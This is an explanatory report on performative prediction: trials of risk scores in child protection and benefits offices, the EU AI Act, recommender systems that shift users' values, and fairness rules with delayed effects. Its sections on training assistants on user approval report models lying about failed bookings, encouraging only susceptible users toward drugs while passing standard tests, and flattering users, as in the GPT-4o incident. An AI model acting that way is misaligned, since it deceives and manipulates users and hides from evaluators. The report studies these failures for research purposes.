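Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17 (p = 0.068). In their January 2025 version, Grimon and Mills had reported a 29% fall. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the way of combining them. The results favour the score, but with p-values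 this close to the usual limit of 0.05, a repeat of the trial could easily show a smaller effect.

Social workers' notes suggest that the score helped by giving them a quick summary of a family's history, which left more time to discuss the new allegation. The workers investigated as many families as before, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score automatically would have produced worse results. A test of the model alone could not have found the benefit, because it came from how people used the model.

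The choice of hospital records also mattered because removals and new reports to the agency both depend on the agency and the people around the family. A visit from a social worker may alert a school, which then reports the family again, so a child who is safer could have more reports. The trial found no detectable effect on removals or new reports, although it was too small to provide much evidence about removals. Hospital records are not completely independent of the agency either, since an investigator may send a child to a doctor, so Grimon and Mills left out the first 30 days after each child entered the trial.

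A second trial had better results on the agency's own measures. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who could see a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Part of that fall could be because children in foster care were no longer at home. Both trials show that a score can improve decisions. But the same kind of tool led to more removals in one county and had no detectable effect on removals in the other, so a third county would have good reason to run its own trial.

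### Why a small trial can mislead

A trial may not show how much people will game a score later, when conditions can be very different. Few people will learn to beat a rule that applies to a hundred applicants for three months, but once it applies to everybody, advice spreads and somebody may start selling it. A trial of Colombia's poverty score that ended in 1996 would have found no clear sign of cheating at the cutoff, because municipal officials did not learn the formula until 1997.

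Competition can also make a small trial misleading. Suppose a college has places for half of its 10,000 applicants, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. It explains the scoring rule to 100 applicants chosen at random, and each of them learns to add five points. Of these 100, 55 now get in instead of 50, so the explanation seems to improve people's chances, but the five extra places are taken from applicants outside the trial. If the college explains the rule to everyone, all the scores rise by five points, the cutoff rises from 50 to 55, and the same people get in as before.

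The Colorado trial may have had a problem of this sort, because an investigator who visits one family has less time for another. If the score had drawn visits away from families without scores, the comparison would have exaggerated its benefit. Grimon and Mills checked whether children without scores did worse on days when more of the other families had scores. They found no sign that they did, but their estimates were imprecise.

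One solution is to randomise whole places instead of people, so that everyone competing for the same help is subject to the same rule. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a version of this for hospitals, in which some caregivers get the model and others do not. But people in one place tend to resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. With 20 offices, 500 claims in each and a correlation of only 0.01 between claims from the same office, the 10,000 claims give researchers about as much information as 1,670 unrelated ones.

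A model's error can also be larger in the whole population than on a sample. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their upper limits on this difference with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them. If those changes were reactions to a model's predictions, a retrained model's average loss would be at most 0.3 higher in the whole population than on the sample, with 95% confidence. This is a weak guarantee, because forecasting 50% for everybody gives a loss of 0.69 on the same scale. Nearly all of the 0.3 comes from the changes in people's records and only 0.01 from the limited sample size, so recruiting more people would barely lower the limit if the same share of them reacted.

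Rodemann and colleagues call this an illustration because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. In a second exercise, they simulated a job centre that sent between 1% and 50% of jobseekers on training courses, and assumed that every course led to a job. The guarantee became weaker as the centre sent a larger share of jobseekers on courses.

### A test plan for a benefits office

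Suppose a government has 40 benefits offices, each with 20,000 claims and 1,000 investigations a year, and wants to know whether a score reduces wrong payments without harming claimants. It gives the score to 20 offices chosen at random and leaves the other 20 to choose investigations as before. Randomising whole offices takes into account that investigating one claim leaves less time to investigate others.

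If the results are good, the government should still keep a few offices without the score after the general launch. Otherwise it will have no offices to compare with once claimants and officials have adapted, and it could mistake the effects of a recession or a change in the law for effects of the score.

Every office also sets aside 100 of its 1,000 investigations for claims drawn at random, which gives 2,000 a year in each group. These checks estimate the true rate of error, and the auditors should not see the scores. If 5% of claims contain errors and the score halves that rate, about 900 independent checks in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Claims within an office tend to be similar, so more checks are needed, and 2,000 should be just enough. To detect a fall from 5% to 4%, the government would need at least 6,700 checks in each group, which would take several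 years.

The offices should save each score, the model version that produced it, whether an official saw the score and what that official did. The last two records would let the government tell a bad score from a good one that nobody used, which Wisconsin could not do. When two claims have almost the same score and an office can investigate only one, it can toss a coin to choose. This gives up almost nothing and shows how an investigation affects people near the cutoff.

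To measure the effects on claimants, the government needs data that the benefits offices do not control. Rent arrears and hospital admissions are possible measures of hardship, and a household survey could find people who are entitled to benefits but have stopped claiming. Before it sees the results, the government should decide which of them matter most.

It should then measure everything again after two or three years, and whenever the rule becomes widely known. It could also publish the rule in ten of the 20 scored offices and keep it secret in the others, much as the Kenyan experiment did with individuals. News travels between towns, so the difference between the two groups of offices would probably understate the effect of publication.

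### Costs and objections

Random checks take investigators' time. If a fifth of the claims picked by the score contain errors, investigating 100 of them finds 20 errors, while investigating 100 random claims finds five. Each office would find 15 fewer errors a year and investigate 95 people with correct claims instead of 80. Making the random checks as light as possible would reduce this burden. A check that needs only a payslip is easier to justify than a search of someone's home.

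A different objection, that a comparison group denies some people a useful tool, is persuasive only if the government already knows the tool is useful. In the tumour example, patients in a comparison group would have been better off. In Colorado, families without a score got the same decision process that every family had before the trial. A trial needs a rule for stopping early, because strong evidence of benefit would remove the case for withholding the score, and strong evidence of harm would remove the case for using it.

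Consent is harder to obtain because claimants cannot take their claim to another government, and many families in Colorado never learn that someone has reported them. But an ordinary launch also happens without consent, and it exposes everyone to the score with less chance of discovering harm. An independent ethics committee and a public description of the trial would be reasonable minimum safeguards.

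Giving out random predictions is the hardest part to defend, because a doctor who receives a made-up forecast may withhold treatment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also note that regulations bar lenders from setting interest rates at random. An organisation can instead randomise who sees the real score, as both child-protection trials did. This shows whether having the score helps, but not what would happen under very different predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to use a model at all where its effects are likely to be subtle and testing is unethical or too expensive, unless another method can detect those effects.

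Some outcomes also take years to observe. Wisconsin scored pupils more than four years before they were due to graduate and trained new models every year, so any graduation results were for a model that schools no longer used. Measures such as attendance can give an earlier warning, but a programme may improve attendance without helping anyone to graduate.

### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses one part of this problem, for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, scoring people for credit and assessing pupils.

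The rule does not apply yet. The European Parliament adopted changes to the Act in June 2026, and the resulting regulation postponed the deadline for these uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year when the whole Act takes effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) says the changes are more cosmetic than real and only bought time.

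The wording of Article 15 leaves gaps. Its feedback rule applies to systems that continue to learn after launch, so it would not cover the hospital's first tumour model, which stayed fixed, even though 30 more patients died. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that its owner replaces every year with one trained on newer records, as Rotterdam did. A developer could also argue that the retrained tumour model's forecasts of 80% and 20% are not biased, because they match the shares of patients who survive.

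## What if the system changes the judgements it is trained to satisfy?

The child-protection trial in Colorado measured its results with hospital records, because a visit from the agency could change how often people reported a family. Many AI systems have no such outside record. A recommender system, which chooses what to show people next on a video or news site, usually learns from engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. A chat assistant learns partly from ratings of its answers. The system may have just influenced the people who supply these clicks and ratings, because a recommendation can change what someone enjoys, and an answer can change what someone believes, before they respond to it.

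### The reader and the gambler

Suppose a user of an app would rate an evening of reading at 8 out of 10 and an evening of gambling at 3. The app can leave these tastes alone, and the user will read. Or it can promote betting games until the user would rate gambling at 10 and reading at 4, and the user will gamble.

| What happens | Rating by the original values | Rating by the shifted values |
|---|---|---|
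| The app leaves the user alone, and the user reads | 8 | 4 |
| The app shifts the user, and the user gambles | 3 | 10 |

If the objective is to satisfy the values the user had at the start, the app should leave the user alone, which scores 8, rather than promote gambling, which scores 3. If the objective is to satisfy whatever values the user ends up with, the app should promote gambling, which now scores 10. Leaving the user alone still scores 8, because the user's values don't change.

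A third objective adds up each evening's rating as the user gives it. Suppose the shift takes one evening, which the user spends gambling and rates at 3, and every later evening gets a 10. Over three evenings, the shift scores 23 points and leaving the user alone scores 24; over four, the totals are 33 and 32. This objective therefore favours leaving the user's tastes alone over a short period and changing them over a longer one.

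More accurate ratings would not settle the matter, because both selves are reporting sincerely. We also can't tell from the numbers that anything bad has happened. The same numbers would describe a user who discovered a new love if we replaced "gambling" with "playing the violin". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that the influence in its own examples can likewise seem desirable under a different story with identical mathematics.

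### Whose values should count?

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that takes a series of actions and receives a reward after each one. A reward is a number that the system is trained to maximise. The standard model uses one fixed function to give the rewards, but in the extended model the function depends on the person's state of mind, v, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions.

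At each step t, the world is in state sₜ, the person is in state of mind vₜ, and the system takes an action aₜ. The rule

T(sₜ₊₁, vₜ₊₁ | sₜ, vₜ, aₜ)

gives the chances of what comes next, for the world and for the person. The reward that someone in state of mind v would give to the step is R_v(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). Because the action affects vₜ₊₁, the system can change the function that will score its later actions.

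A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best under every state of mind the person could reach. The reading example is ambiguous, so the designer has to choose which state of mind's values to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table applies them to the reading example over seven evenings, assuming the user's tastes would stay the same without the app.

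| Whose values score each step | Best action | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | Shift | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| The person's at the end | Shift | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | Leave alone | Holds people to values they would outgrow |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Gives no credit for improving on them |
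| The person's at that moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Leave alone | May rule out almost every action |
| The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Rewards clickbait |
| Those the designer considers right | Depends on the designer | Someone has to choose them |
| All those the person could have, each at least as satisfied as without the system | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

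Recommenders that plan for long-term engagement resemble the first objective, because they add up people's reactions as they occur. Chat assistants often learn from people who compare finished answers. This is closer to the second objective, because an answer has already had its effect by the time somebody judges it.

Scoring by the values people had at the start prevents the system from raising its score by changing the standard. But this protected the user in the reading example only because they preferred reading when they started using the app. If a friend has already introduced the user to betting by then, the app will score gambling at 10 and reading at 4, and keep the user gambling. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is already a conspiracy theorist when a system learns his preferences. The system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it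 tries to draw him back in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every year might not help, because he would probably ask for more of the same.

This objective can also lead a system to change people to satisfy their old values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

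Scoring the system by the values people would have had without it allows for ordinary changes in those values. If a gambler would have lost interest within a month, the app gains nothing after that by keeping the habit going. But if the gambler would never have stopped unaided, the app loses points for helping them stop.

The last objective in the table, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, permits influence only if every self the person could become would be at least as satisfied as if the system did nothing. Suppose the app can find better books, which would raise the score for an evening of reading from 8 to 9 by the original values and from 4 to 5 by the shifted ones. Both selves approve, so the app may recommend them. It may not promote gambling, because the reader objects, and it may not help a gambler stop, because the gambler objects. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful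 action passes this test, the designers should ask whether to build the system.

Even this cautious rule needs a definition of doing nothing. An app can do nothing by sending no notifications, but a search engine has to put its results in some order. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows what each self would want and how every action would change the person, though no company does. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between selves is hard even with perfect information.

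### How far ahead should a system look?

A system that looks only a few steps ahead has less reason to change people slowly. In the reading example, an app that counts three evenings or fewer doesn't shift the user to gambling. Carroll and colleagues studied simple cases where a person has two possible sets of values and can't return to the first after leaving it. They proved that if the average reward after the shift is higher than the best average the system could get without it, then causing the shift yields more total reward over a long enough period. In the reading example, the average is 10 after the shift and 8 before, so four evenings are enough.

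Looking only one step ahead is also risky. A misleading headline can win a click now but reduce trust in the site later, and a system that counts only the next click ignores that loss. This is one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods. Because a longer period includes people's later reactions, it discourages influence that they come to resent and encourages influence that they come to like, whether or not they would have agreed to it beforehand.

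### Training an assistant on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a chat assistant to get a thumbs-up from users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other AI models to play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the assistant towards the answers the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process.

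Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the trained assistant often claimed the booking had gone through. In another, it encouraged people who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. It also agreed more strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

In another setting, closer to the reading example, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. Users who went ahead had a good experience at first and gave the rest of the conversation higher ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but it includes both steps of the mechanism, in which the assistant changes what the user does and the result changes how the user judges the assistant.

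Most real users would probably not reward an assistant for encouraging drug use. So in the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of the users susceptible, and the assistant still learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage only them. A check of average behaviour could easily miss this. After training, the assistant did no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them when they are wrong.

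The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety data into the training examples improved the test scores more than the behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the examples. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant began talking people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

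These models were far weaker than today's, and the experiment involved no real people. Ratings from real users played a part in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, led it to flatter people, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

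Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI gave more weight to the trial and released the update. User approval could therefore have favoured flattery both in training and in the choice between versions.

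OpenAI's first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait, but it will not help if they grow to like it. The user in the reading example, for instance, is most satisfied in the long run as a gambler. In its later account, OpenAI made the more useful promise to let testers' doubts block a release even when the trial results look good.

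### Do flattering answers change the people who rate them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did when answering similar requests for advice. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where the forum's readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

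The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds of chat. Half talked to an assistant that affirmed what they had done, and half to one that did not.

People who talked to the affirming assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the assistant more and said they were more likely to return. In another experiment, telling people whether the advice came from an AI or a human did not detectably change how it affected their judgement of the conflict.

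A single conversation can change both how people judge themselves and how they rate the assistant. People could have given higher ratings simply because they enjoyed being told they were right. But someone the assistant has persuaded will also think its answer more accurate, so the answer would have partly influenced its own rating. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also had no neutral assistant, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after one conversation, not how people behaved over months of use.

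Collections of ordinary ratings show a weaker preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to examine three sets of human comparisons between answers. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third.

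Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right, and people did not always reward flattery. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the results depended heavily on who was rating. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study their values, it was 2.3 points against.

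### How training magnifies a small preference

A weak preference among raters can still have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about training with rewards. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer y with a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(βr(y)),

where r(y) is the reward for the answer and β is how hard training pushes for high rewards.

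Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it in 55 of 100 comparisons. The usual formula for turning comparisons into rewards gives agreement an advantage of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the original model agreed 20% of the time, the trained model will agree 41% of the time when β is 5, and 65% of the time when β is 10.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement with a false belief. For each of a set of questions, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. When they had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others.

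Their proposed fix subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the example, λ is 0.2, which cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at 20%. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues have not tested it from start to finish, although they cite an earlier study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. It would not help the reader in the first example, who held no false belief.

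Another remedy is to take ratings from someone other than the user. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who both write the question and rate the answer favour agreement more, because they may make the same mistake in both. Williams and colleagues add that a system usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its answers to that person's weaknesses. But a paid rater may not know what the user needed.

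Using an AI as the rater does not remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI graders whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Two other papers propose changes to the training method. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum, which favours answers that are more common than people expected, and *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) focuses on the preferences used in training.

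Sycophancy can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore need testing with those memories in place.

### Giving credit only for permitted effects

A designer can remove the reward for changing people's values without deciding which values are best. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it deliberately. Political beliefs are one example. Their method rewards a system for what it achieves by permitted routes, but not for what it achieves by changing anything delicate.

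Let U(a, z) be the reward when the system takes action a and the delicate part is in state z. The action can change z, so ordinary training chooses the action that maximises

U(a, Z(a)),

where Z(a) is the state that the action produces. A path-specific objective instead maximises

U(a, Z(a₀)),

where a₀ is a default action, such as sending no recommendations. The system's own action no longer affects the second term. In the reading example, the app has to score an evening of gambling by the tastes the user would have had without it. That gives 3, so promoting gambling no longer pays. Finding better books still raises the score from 8 to 9, because it improves the evening without relying on a change in taste.

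Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short route. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into the river. If the person's position counts as delicate, training scores the short route as though the person were still standing there, so the agent takes the long route. A simple penalty for pushing would work here too, but nobody could list every unacceptable way to change someone's beliefs.

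If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because removing its incentive to cause harm does not give it an incentive to prevent or repair harm.

The method also doesn't prevent unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues tried it in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating readers' interests as delicate but allowing the system to win their loyalty with good recommendations. The recommendations stayed about as accurate and interests drifted more slowly, but they still drifted because people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more by repeating the same topics. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. Readers'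 interests would not be stable in this sense if the articles people find most interesting also happened to radicalise them.

The designer also has to draw the causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, and mark the delicate parts. If the designer marks a user's tastes but forgets loneliness, an app that makes people lonelier, so that they value its company more, would still get full credit. The designer must then estimate what people would have been like under the default action, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step, so the calculation relies on a simulation or further assumptions. They also call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision.

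### Which influence is legitimate?

A path-specific objective gives no credit for any change in the protected values, even one that the person would welcome. Bringing about such changes is partly what teachers and therapists are for, so a blanket rule would be a poor fit for an AI tutor. Carroll and colleagues cite Ammann's work on the alternative of specifying which changes of value are legitimate.

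On one account, a change is illegitimate if it seriously weakens people's ability to direct or correct the change. A language course passes this test because students choose it, know what it is for and can leave. A feed that gradually changes people's tastes by rearranging what they see fails because they took no active part in the change. On this account, performative prediction is a major danger because a firm that profits from predictable customers may simplify their tastes. For example, an assistant that predicts what someone wants for dinner could become more accurate by narrowing that person's tastes to burgers and chips.

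Critics reply that the main concern is not predictability but incentivised influence, where training rewards a system for changing people. The betting app changes its user because gambling earns a higher rating, and training would equally reward making the user's tastes more erratic if that raised the rating. Many recommenders choose only the item most likely to get the next click, and clickbait may make people less predictable later. If people's tastes become more alike, that may be a side effect, as it could be with television.

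The critics are right that incentives to influence people and side effects need different remedies. Changing the reward can remove an incentive, but the simulated news service shows that side effects need separate limits. The distinction is less clear for a company than for a single model, because a company that keeps whichever version of its model brings the most people back may select for influence that no version was trained to have. The distinction also matters little to someone whose tastes have narrowed.

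In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) question the idea that people have finished preferences for a system to respect or disturb. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants to goals, identity and values, and as partly constructed through interaction. Even measuring a preference can change it. For example, people like a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. The user's 8 for reading might have been a 6 if the app had asked at the end of a tiring day. Society also accepts some deliberate shaping of preferences, such as teaching children to be fair and discouraging smoking.

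Kanwal and Tran would therefore judge how preferences develop over time, asking among other things whether people endorse the changes on reflection and are protected from manipulation. This approach suits education and therapy better than a ban on influence does. But the system can also influence people's reflection, so someone who has become a gambler may sincerely endorse the change.

A designer can reduce that problem by asking people whether they want a change before it begins, asking again afterwards when they know how it happened, and making the change easy to reverse. The betting app fails the first step because its user never agreed to become a gambler.

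These checks can still conflict. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would respect her attempt to direct her own life, while ordering the food would respect her ability to change course. The assistant could avoid part of the conflict by asking at the start how she may cancel the arrangement, for instance by giving a day's notice.

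## What should a system that acts on people be asked to achieve?

An AI assistant with one user can ask that user what to aim for, but a benefits office has thousands of claimants who want different things, and it also answers to taxpayers and a legislature. Somebody has to choose an objective for the office's system, and that choice can greatly change how the office treats claimants.

Suppose the office receives 20,000 claims, all from people who are entitled to something. People with steady incomes file 16,000 of them, and 2% of those contain an error. People whose earnings vary from month to month file the other 4,000, and 20% of those contain an error. Half of the errors cause overpayments and half cause underpayments of the same size. The office can leave people with irregular earnings alone, send them a long questionnaire, or phone them to help with the form. Suppose the questionnaire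 makes half of them give up their claims and changes nothing for the rest, while the phone call cuts the group's error rate to 12%.

Benefits are worth 10 units on average to each person who gets them, and an ordinary claim takes 1 unit of effort. The phone call raises the effort to 2 units and the questionnaire raises it to 4.

| | No contact | Questionnaire | Phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 1,120 | 720 | 800 |
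| Entitled people who get nothing | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Performative risk (squared error) | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Benefits minus effort, in total | 180,000 | 156,000 | 176,000 |

The performative risk assumes that the office updates its forecasts to match the new error rates.

### Six possible objectives

In the next table, θ covers the office's way of contacting people as well as its forecasts.

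| Objective | Formula or rule | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on past data | Minimise the average of ℓ(z; θ) over old claims | None |
| Low performative risk | Minimise the average of ℓ(z; θ) over claims from D(θ) | Questionnaire |
| Correct payments after people respond | Minimise wrong payments plus entitled people who get nothing | Phone call |
| Wellbeing minus burden | Maximise the total of (value of benefits − effort of claiming) | No contact |
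| Performative risk with a cap on influence | Minimise performative risk, but change at most 5% of people's records | Phone call |
| No individual scoring | Check claims at random or by a published rule | Depends on the rule |

Accuracy on past data gives no guidance here, because the office begins with the same forecasts of 2% and 20% whichever policy it adopts.

Performative risk accounts for how people respond to the system, but the questionnaire still does better on this measure because it drives away the people whose claims are hardest to predict. It also does better on a simple count of wrong payments, for a similar reason. The office avoids this problem only if it counts each entitled person who gets nothing as a mistake, which brings the questionnaire's total to 2,720. The office needs a household survey to get that figure.

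An objective of wellbeing minus burden favours no contact, because overpayments and underpayments cancel out for claimants as a group. It would also favour paying anybody who asked, entitled or not. The objective therefore needs a limit on wrong payments, such as a maximum of 900. With that limit, the phone call is the best permitted policy.

A cap on influence is useful when people can't agree on what a good outcome is, or when the designers may have overlooked some kind of harm. The questionnaire changes the records of 10% of claimants and the phone call 1.6%, so a cap of 5% rules out the questionnaire but allows the phone call. But the cap would also rule out a simpler form that led another 2,000 entitled people to claim.

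Without individual scoring, 1,000 random checks would find about 56 errors, compared with 200 if all 1,000 were of people with irregular earnings. But the office could publish a rule that it will phone everyone whose earnings vary, which requires no model. The rule works as well as a score here because the example includes only one useful fact about each claim. Real claims include more, although in Wisconsin, facts about schools and districts were as useful as individual scores for deciding where to send help.

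### Choosing decisions for their results

An objective can reward good outcomes directly. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) contrasts two losses for a prediction ŷ and an outcome y, where y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The forecasting loss, (ŷ − y)², is low when the prediction is right, even if the outcome is bad. The steering loss, 1 − y, is low whenever the outcome is good, regardless of the prediction's accuracy.

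Kim and Perdomo propose learning the chance of each outcome under each available decision, then applying whatever objective the decision-maker prefers, so designers don't have to choose one of these losses before training. Suppose a claimant with irregular earnings has a 20% chance of a wrong payment with no contact and 12% with a phone call, which costs £30 in staff time. If a wrong payment does £200 of harm, the expected cost is £40 without a call and £54 with one, so the office should not phone. If the harm is £500, the expected costs are £100 and £90, so the office should phone. Changing the value of the harm doesn't require retraining.

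Kim and Perdomo proved that a single model of manageable size can support nearly optimal decisions for many objectives, including contradictory ones, where "optimal" means as good as the best rule in a set chosen beforehand. The result holds even when the true relationship between decisions and outcomes is too complicated to learn in full. Unlike the theorem about retraining, it doesn't require the effects of decisions to be weak.

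The method needs records of randomly assigned decisions, which may be hard to justify collecting. It also assumes that decisions change people's outcomes but not their features, so it excludes strategic classification. The office could use it to decide whom to phone this year. But if claimants later start to report irregular earnings to get help with the form, the estimates may no longer apply.

### Delayed effects of fairness rules

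A rule meant to protect a group can harm it if the designers consider only the decision and not what follows. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a bank that lends to two groups, one of them disadvantaged. They measured the effect on a group by the average change in its credit scores:

Δμ = the sum over scores x of π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the average change in score that a loan causes.

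Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the score, on average, of anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. If the bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, it will lend only to people with at least an 80% chance. Suppose a fairness rule then requires the bank to lend to the same share of a disadvantaged group as of an advantaged one. To comply, it might lend to people in the disadvantaged group with a 60% chance of repaying, whose scores would fall by 10 points on average.

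Liu and colleagues proved that this rule can raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's average score. The same is true of equal opportunity, which in lending means approving the same share of creditworthy people in each group. A bank that only maximises profit never lowers the average if, as in the example, it is more cautious about lending than the borrower should be about borrowing. But it may turn away people whom a loan would help. Fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

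As an alternative, they suggest maximising Δμ for the disadvantaged group while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank would lend to people whose chance of repaying is below 80%, but no lower than two thirds, and would stop sooner if it reached the profit limit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead treats delayed effects as constraints that a model must satisfy whatever else it is trained to do.

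Both approaches need a good estimate of how a decision will affect people. The bank model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a rejection doesn't affect a person's score. It uses credit scores to represent how people are doing, so a borrower who skips meals to make repayments would count as a success.

### Who ends up with what?

Fairness tests usually compare predictions between groups, but an unemployed person cares more about finding work than about a fair score. Zezulka and Genin (2024) argue in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* that designers should forecast how a system will change the distribution of social goods, such as jobs. They call this prospective fairness.

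They tested the idea with records of unemployed people in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. For each person, they estimated the chance of staying out of work for another year under each of six kinds of programme and with no programme. Vocational and computer courses lowered the risk by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search and employment programmes raised it slightly. They then simulated an office that gives priority to people with high risk scores and sends each one to the most effective programme with a free place. The table gives the percentage who become long-term unemployed.

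| Policy | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original outcomes | 43.6 | 39.7 | 3.9 |
| Scores without a fairness rule | 40.4 | 37.2 | 3.2 |
| Scores with equal opportunity | 40.9 | 36.8 | 4.1 |
| No fairness rule, five times as many places | 35.1 | 34.2 | 0.9 |
| Equal opportunity, five times as many places | 36.2 | 33.2 | 3.0 |

Women had higher risk scores, so without a fairness rule they got more of the places on effective courses. An equal opportunity rule made women's and men's scores more alike, so some of those places went to men. Both groups still did better than before, but the gap between them widened slightly.

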